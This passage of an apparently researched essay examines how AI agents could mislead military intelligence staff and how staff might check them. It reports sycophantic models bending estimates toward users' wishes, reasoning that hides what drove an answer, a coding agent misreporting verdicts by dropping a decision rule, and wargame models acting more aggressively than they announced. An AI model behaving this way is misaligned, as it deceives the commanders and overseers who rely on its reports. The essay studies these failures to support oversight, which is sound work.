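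The experiment closest to an analyst's work is in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026), which used a simulated dataset in which some hospitals merged and raised their prices. Allen and Peterson set the true effect themselves, an average rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period, so they knew the correct answer. They gave the data to 14 models from four companies and told each model that the user wanted to "determine" whether prices rose, to "show" that they rose, or to "show" that they did not. They repeated the experiment with the same data relabelled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 runs.

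The evidence was the same each time, so a reliable analyst would have reported the same estimate, but the best models often did not. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, estimates from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero, although these models were among the most accurate with the neutral wording.

Some of this may be obedience, since a user who writes "use the attached dataset to show this effect" could be asking for an advocate's case, as a lawyer might. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant can adapt its presentation to the user's wishes but should not change its estimate. That is the right standard for intelligence, although an officer who gave a human analyst the same instruction might also get a slanted answer.

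The finding that better models shift more is less certain. Allen and Peterson measured the shift as a share of the neutral estimate, so a fall from 4% to 1% counts as a 75% shift. A weak model that finds no price rise when asked neutrally has no estimate to reduce, so it can look steady only because it missed the effect. More accurate models may therefore not be more sycophantic in general. The experiment does show that a model can answer a neutral question accurately and still get a loaded one wrong.

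A commander may unintentionally word a question in a way that favors one answer. An agent told to "confirm that the reserve can stay where it is" can tell which answer would be welcome. Staff can check for this by asking once for the case that the brigade will cross and once for the case that it won't. If the agent puts the chance of a crossing at 60% the first time and 20% the second, the wording has affected the result, and the staff should distrust both figures.

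Questioning the agent afterwards is of limited use. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models treated a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong. An officer who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore lead the agent to change a correct assessment, and can't tell from the change alone whether the agent has corrected a mistake or just given in. The paper suggests training models to hold their position when they have good reason to be confident, but an agent that held its position with misplaced confidence would also be dangerous.

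*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared models' reasoning with and without a biased prompt and found that sycophancy was not clearly visible in length, sentence structure, sophistication or sentiment. To detect it, an analyst would have to compare the answer with the evidence, or with an answer to a neutral version of the question.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) separates changes in the facts that a model reports from changes in tone alone. If an agent writes "only six trucks" for an officer who expects no crossing and "six trucks" for a colleague, the count is still correct. Reporting four trucks to the officer would be more serious because it leaves out information. Researchers often use another model to judge such differences, but that model can also make errors. The paper cites a test of 14 models as judges in which some were inconsistent in up to 66% of cases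 when the researchers turned a positive question into a negative one. Allen and Peterson also used a model to classify their results, but a human assistant checked 46 of them and mostly agreed.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) examines models' analyses of international conflicts by giving a model the same facts and task but changing the user's stated nationality. Each pair of answers scores +1 if the analysis shifts towards the user's country, −1 if it shifts away and 0 if it does neither. A military command could make the same comparison with users who favour different courses of action.

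The danger may be greater in armed forces, where subordinates already have reasons to agree with their superiors. Tyler Xuan Saltsman makes a similar claim in Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, but his company sells an alternative to the models he criticises.

### Fitting the existing estimate

A model can favour a conclusion even if its user has expressed no preference. For example, the system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe is rewarded for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine", so it may stick to that doctrine against an enemy who fights differently.

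Human analysts made the best-known error of this kind. Graves recalls that in October 1973 Israel had several signs that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war. Its intelligence officers gave these signs too little weight because they believed that Egypt would wait until it could control the air and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. An AI agent trained on those officers' past assessments might have learned the same assumptions.

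An agent could make matters worse by searching for evidence that fits an existing hypothesis. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that someone who receives data selected to match their current hypothesis grows more confident in it without getting closer to the truth. They also ran an experiment in which 557 people had to discover the rule in a puzzle.

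The effect can be large in the river example. Suppose a report of defensive digging is twice as likely if the brigade intends to stay as it is if the brigade intends to cross. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that it will stay by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. But if the agent looked specifically for reports of digging and would have found ten whatever the brigade intended, the commander can learn nothing from their number, and the odds should not change. The agent's summary might list the same ten reports whether or not it had searched selectively.

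The experiment behind this argument about evidence did not involve doctrine. To test the argument directly, researchers would train an agent on exercises in which the enemy follows its manual, then give it exercises in which the enemy crosses a river at night in small groups without a bridge. They would also need exercises in which the enemy changed only something irrelevant, such as the paint on its trucks. Otherwise they couldn't tell an agent that had learned to defend the doctrine from one that does badly with anything new.

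### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

The evidence on escalation comes from the most military setting, but that setting still differs from intelligence analysis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played opposing sides in nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so 72–75% of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Claude became less reliable as the crises grew worse. Once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, 70% of Claude's mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the final turn while insisting that it would strike only military targets. A rule that simulated accidents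 then turned this into an all-out nuclear war, so the model did not choose that outcome by itself.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises as evidence that advanced models have a strong bias towards escalation when time is short. This evidence is a good reason not to let such a model choose military actions. But a player in a wargame is trying to win, and deceiving an opponent can be sound strategy, so the result doesn't show that the same model would deceive its own commander or recommend escalation when asked for advice.

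In intelligence analysis, the equivalent bias would be subtler. An agent might too often interpret an ambiguous movement, such as guns being moved near a river, as preparation for an attack. A command could measure this by giving an agent reports from many past exercises, only some of which ended in an attack, and comparing its estimated probabilities of attack with what happened. Exercises would work better than famous crises because the model's training data probably includes how the crises ended.

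## Experiments on how people read and check machine outputs

An agent that pursues the wrong objective does less harm if the operator reading its output notices. To notice, the operator needs to know which sources an answer is based on, how uncertain the answer is, what the agent left out and which question it actually answered.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, applies to every US intelligence agency. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, issued it. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, weigh alternative explanations and identify important gaps. It also defines words for likelihood, so that "unlikely" means a 20–45% chance and "very unlikely" means 5–20%.

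An analyst who meets these standards shows the reader where an assessment is weak, but a language model can produce text in the same form without doing the underlying work.

### A summary that appears to meet the standards

Suppose an agent at the river produces this summary on Friday morning:

> A crossing before Sunday night is unlikely. Satellite images and intercepted radio traffic place the brigade's bridging company sixty kilometres to the rear. The brigade could cross in amphibious vehicles instead, but there are no reports of preparations for this. The arrival of bridging equipment near the ferry landing would make a crossing more likely.

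It contains a standard term for likelihood, two kinds of source, an alternative and an indicator that would change the judgment. The agent's log could still look like this:

| What the directive requires | What the summary contains | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and their quality | Satellite images and radio traffic | The images are four days old, and the radio traffic is one short intercept |
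| Likelihood, with the reasons for uncertainty | "Unlikely" | The model generated the word, and nobody has checked how often events it calls unlikely happen |
| Important assumptions | None | The agent assumed that a crossing needs a bridge |
| Plausible alternatives | Amphibious vehicles | The agent never searched for reports of them |
| Important gaps | None | The agent had no access to the patrol reports |

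Every sentence in the summary may be true. The agent found no reports of amphibious preparations because it didn't look for any.

Under the directive, agencies must also regularly review their finished products against these standards. A reviewer with only the text would probably approve this summary, so reviewers of an agent's work also need the log.

The directive does not specifically require a product to state which question it answers. This omission matters less for human analysts, who can ask the commander what a requirement means. A line at the top of an agent's product, such as "Question answered: can the brigade build a bridge before Sunday night?", would let the commander spot a misread requirement in seconds.

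### Who follows wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, for example when a commander holds back the reserve because of the summary above. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for example when a staff never looks at the wood behind the ferry landing because no alert appeared.

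Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries reacted to advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

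Willingness to change an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with people's background in AI. The researchers measured background through quiz questions, experience and general familiarity. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated a 20% chance of switching for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

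The fall at the highest level of AI knowledge is less certain than the rise before it, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching is also a poor measure of bias by itself, since someone who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. In the practice rounds, participants were right about 53% of the time on a task with two possible answers, so many were close to guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice.

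Those participants were members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. For the easier rounds, in which the features needed for the right answer were visible, they estimated how often each group followed an AI's wrong advice:

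- Cadets: 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%)
- Comparison group: 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%)

Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the rounds they analysed, including those where the advice was right.

The researchers think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the other group's 52%, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The estimates adjust for practice scores and AI background, so skill and familiarity are less likely explanations, but they remain possible.

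Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of rounds and the comparison group in 45.1%. This finding is doubtful because the analysis was supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right half the time at random, that should happen in about half of the easier rounds with AI advice, or about 260 rounds for the cadets. The paper reports 516, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the extra rounds are ones in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many of the "rejections" were cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

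Both experiments may also understate automation bias in ordinary work. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. An officer who opens an agent's summary usually sees the conclusion first. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which are the main danger when an agent selects what appears on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, though its participants were students. They cite earlier attitude surveys in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but wanted tight limits on its use. A more relevant experiment would give serving analysts a deadline and an agent's partly incorrect summary of many reports.

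### Officials who wanted more proof

In a discussion exercise, senior officials were more suspicious of machine outputs than the automation-bias research might suggest. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people, mostly from the UK government, and ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute. The exercise asked the officials to respond to a threat to an election using invented results from a machine-learning classifier.

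The officials examined these results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to use it to start an investigation, but wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret before taking any high-stakes action. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model.

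This was not a controlled experiment, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The officials also knew that the exercise was about AI. They might examine AI results less closely in daily work, where AI may be an unmentioned step in a long process.

Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measurements to accuracy and past consistency, then combine the two into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would feed into the standard British terms for probability. A single rating suits a minister with five minutes to read, but it hides why confidence is low. Two reports on the river might both receive a middling rating, one because the images are old and the other because nobody has tested the model on trucks under trees. The commander should order a new image in the first case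 and ask an analyst to look at the existing one in the second. Hughes and colleagues would provide more detail on request, but this only helps readers who know to ask for it.

### When explanations help

*Trusting the Tool* summarises mixed findings on whether people make fewer mistakes when a system explains its answers. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

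An analyst can see in a few seconds whether an arrow on a photograph points to three pontoon trucks. An agent might instead explain that nine days of radio traffic resemble the brigade's behaviour before an earlier withdrawal. To check that, the analyst would have to read nine days of transcripts and find the records of the withdrawal. Most people would accept or reject the explanation based on how sensible it sounded.

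Fluent text makes this harder. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. Krohley's *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece with no measurements, warns of a similar "illusion of understanding" among users of military AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) discusses a review of research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they already have a lot to attend to. Relying on long explanations is therefore a bad idea in a headquarters under attack.

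### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

Many recent models generate a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text showed what determined the answer, an operator could check it for bad reasons.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time (reported in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Reasoning that left out the hint's influence was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator shouldn't treat a long explanation as a sign of candour.

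Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Across all the models, hints about what the user wanted to hear were acknowledged 53.9% of the time. This is worrying for a headquarters, where an agent may have many clues about what the commander hopes is true.

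The figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. In separate work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without hints and found that models trained to reason at length gave more faithful accounts than other models, though not entirely faithful ones.

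Young's most useful finding for operators is that a keyword search found the acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning passages but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Suppose that an officer's known preference influences 20 of an agent's 100 assessments, and that the agent never reports an influence that wasn't there. An officer who reads only the final answers will see the influence mentioned in about 6 of them. Of the other 94 assessments, 14 (15%) will also have been influenced, so the officer learns very little from the absence of a warning. An analyst who also reads the reasoning will see the influence mentioned in 17 or 18 assessments, and only about 3% of the rest will have been influenced.

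The second figure is probably too optimistic, since a keyword search can count a passage that mentions a hint and then dismisses it. A unit should still save the reasoning text along with the answer, because an admission in it is good evidence of a problem, even though the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer has no problem.

### Links, ratings and second opinions

Source links are the easiest remedy. In the river summary, a reader could follow a link from "satellite images" to the images and see that they were four days old. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, already requires analysts to take their descriptions of intelligence sources from the original documents and to explain any substantial change. An agent that changed "a villager who has been wrong before" to "a local source" would break that rule, and an analyst could see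 the change by opening the link. But links lead only to what the agent cited, so an analyst looking for omissions still needs the log or a sample of discarded items.

A stated level of confidence is quick to read but easy to misuse. Directive 203 distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning are, and forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence. An analyst could put the likelihood of a crossing at 30% with high confidence after a week of clear images, or with low confidence after a week of fog. The directive gives percentages for likelihood but doesn't define levels of confidence, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently. An agent trained on their reports could learn the terms without learning a consistent meaning for them.

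*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes work on systems that would calculate and display uncertainty for analysts. Such a display helps only if the figures are right. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so the label misled the cadets who paid attention to it. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the label as good judgment, and outside the experiment it would be. A unit could test its own agent by collecting 100 events that the agent called unlikely. If the agent uses the directive's scale correctly, between 20 and 45 of them should have happened.

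A second analysis can catch mistakes that the reader of the first would never see, but its value depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two agents each miss 20% of important developments. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same development 4% of the time. If half of each agent's misses have a shared cause, such as a database that neither can open, both miss the same development about 11% of the time. Two copies of one model with the same instruction and files would probably do worse still.

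*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, analyse data on immigration and social policy in 20 independent runs. Their estimates broadly agreed with those of human researchers who had studied the same data. When a prompt asked Claude Code to confirm the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of its verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Code reached those verdicts by leaving out the rule for turning an estimate into a conclusion.

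Allen and Peterson found that a loaded request could change the estimates, so a staff should compare both the estimates and the conclusions. At the river, the staff could decide in advance that a crossing counts as likely if at least three of five listed indicators are present. The staff could then ask each agent which indicators it had found, and apply the rule itself. If two agents found the same indicators but reached different verdicts, the staff would know that the problem was in the interpretation.

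### Seeded errors and shared work

A unit can also test its readers by planting known mistakes in some summaries and counting how many they catch. None of the experiments above tried this, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that supports it indirectly, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional planted mistakes might keep readers alert when a system is usually right.

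If an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The unit also has to count how often the officer rejects correct summaries, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The planted errors should resemble real ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and find, but a missing report about amphibious vehicles is much harder to find and more likely to matter. Someone must remove every planted error before a commander acts on it, so these tests are safer in exercises than in live operations.

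Other remedies begin before the summary is written. The tool built by van Diggelen and colleagues has a collaborative mode in which the user and the agents investigate together. The agents search and cross-check large amounts of data, while the user contributes general knowledge and a sense of which leads are promising. In the river case, an analyst who saw the agent's plan could add "search for amphibious vehicles" before the search began. That takes less time than discovering the omission afterwards, and the analyst would understand the result better. Van Diggelen and colleagues had not yet tested which forms of collaboration were most effective.

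When an analyst and an agent work together, the analyst can introduce mistakes too. An analyst who already believes that the brigade will stay may steer the agent towards reports of defensive digging. The analyst can guard against this by writing down an estimate, and the evidence that would change it, before the agent starts. This also forces the analyst to decide first, as in the aircraft experiments.

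Annett and Giordano recommend that operators engage differently with systems at different levels of autonomy. For a system that only collects and sorts data, operators should interpret and check each output. For one that ranks options, they should also question its assumptions, because the ranking begins to shape what they see before they deliberate. For systems that carry out tasks themselves, Annett and Giordano call for compulsory checkpoints. They offer no data, but most of the agents discussed here rank options, so under this scheme operators would need time to question the agents' assumptions.

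### Seventy-two seconds

How much time an operator would have is unknown. Two separate claims about Maven are that the army's goal is 1,000 decisions an hour and that the targeting cell has about 20 people. If a cell of that size met that goal, each person would have about 72 seconds per decision. No public account describes a unit of that size working at that rate.

The table shows what different checks would cost, using invented but fairly generous times.

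| What the operator does | Time per recommendation | Recommendations 20 people can handle in an hour | People needed for 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the question and the summary, then decides | 60 seconds | 1,200 | 17 |
| Also opens one source | 120 seconds | 600 | 34 |
| Also opens two more sources, reads the search log and compares a second analysis | 400 seconds | 180 | 112 |

With 72 seconds per item, an operator can read a short summary but cannot open a source each time. That might be enough time to check a picture of a tank, since participants in the aircraft experiments had at most ten seconds per image. It is not enough to find the mistakes in the river summary, because none of them is visible in the text.

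The 20 people could instead check some recommendations thoroughly and the rest quickly. They have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour. If *x* recommendations get the full 400 seconds and the others get 60, then

400*x* + 60(1,000 − *x*) = 72,000, so *x* ≈ 35

The staff could fully check 35 of the 1,000 recommendations. If 100 were wrong and the staff chose the 35 at random, they would fully check only three or four of the wrong ones.

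If the staff checked the 35 recommendations in which the agent was least confident, its confident mistakes would get only a quick look. It would be safer to check the recommendations that would do the most damage if they were wrong, such as a strike near a school, and a few of the others at random. If more than 35 an hour could do serious damage, the unit would need more people or fewer recommendations.
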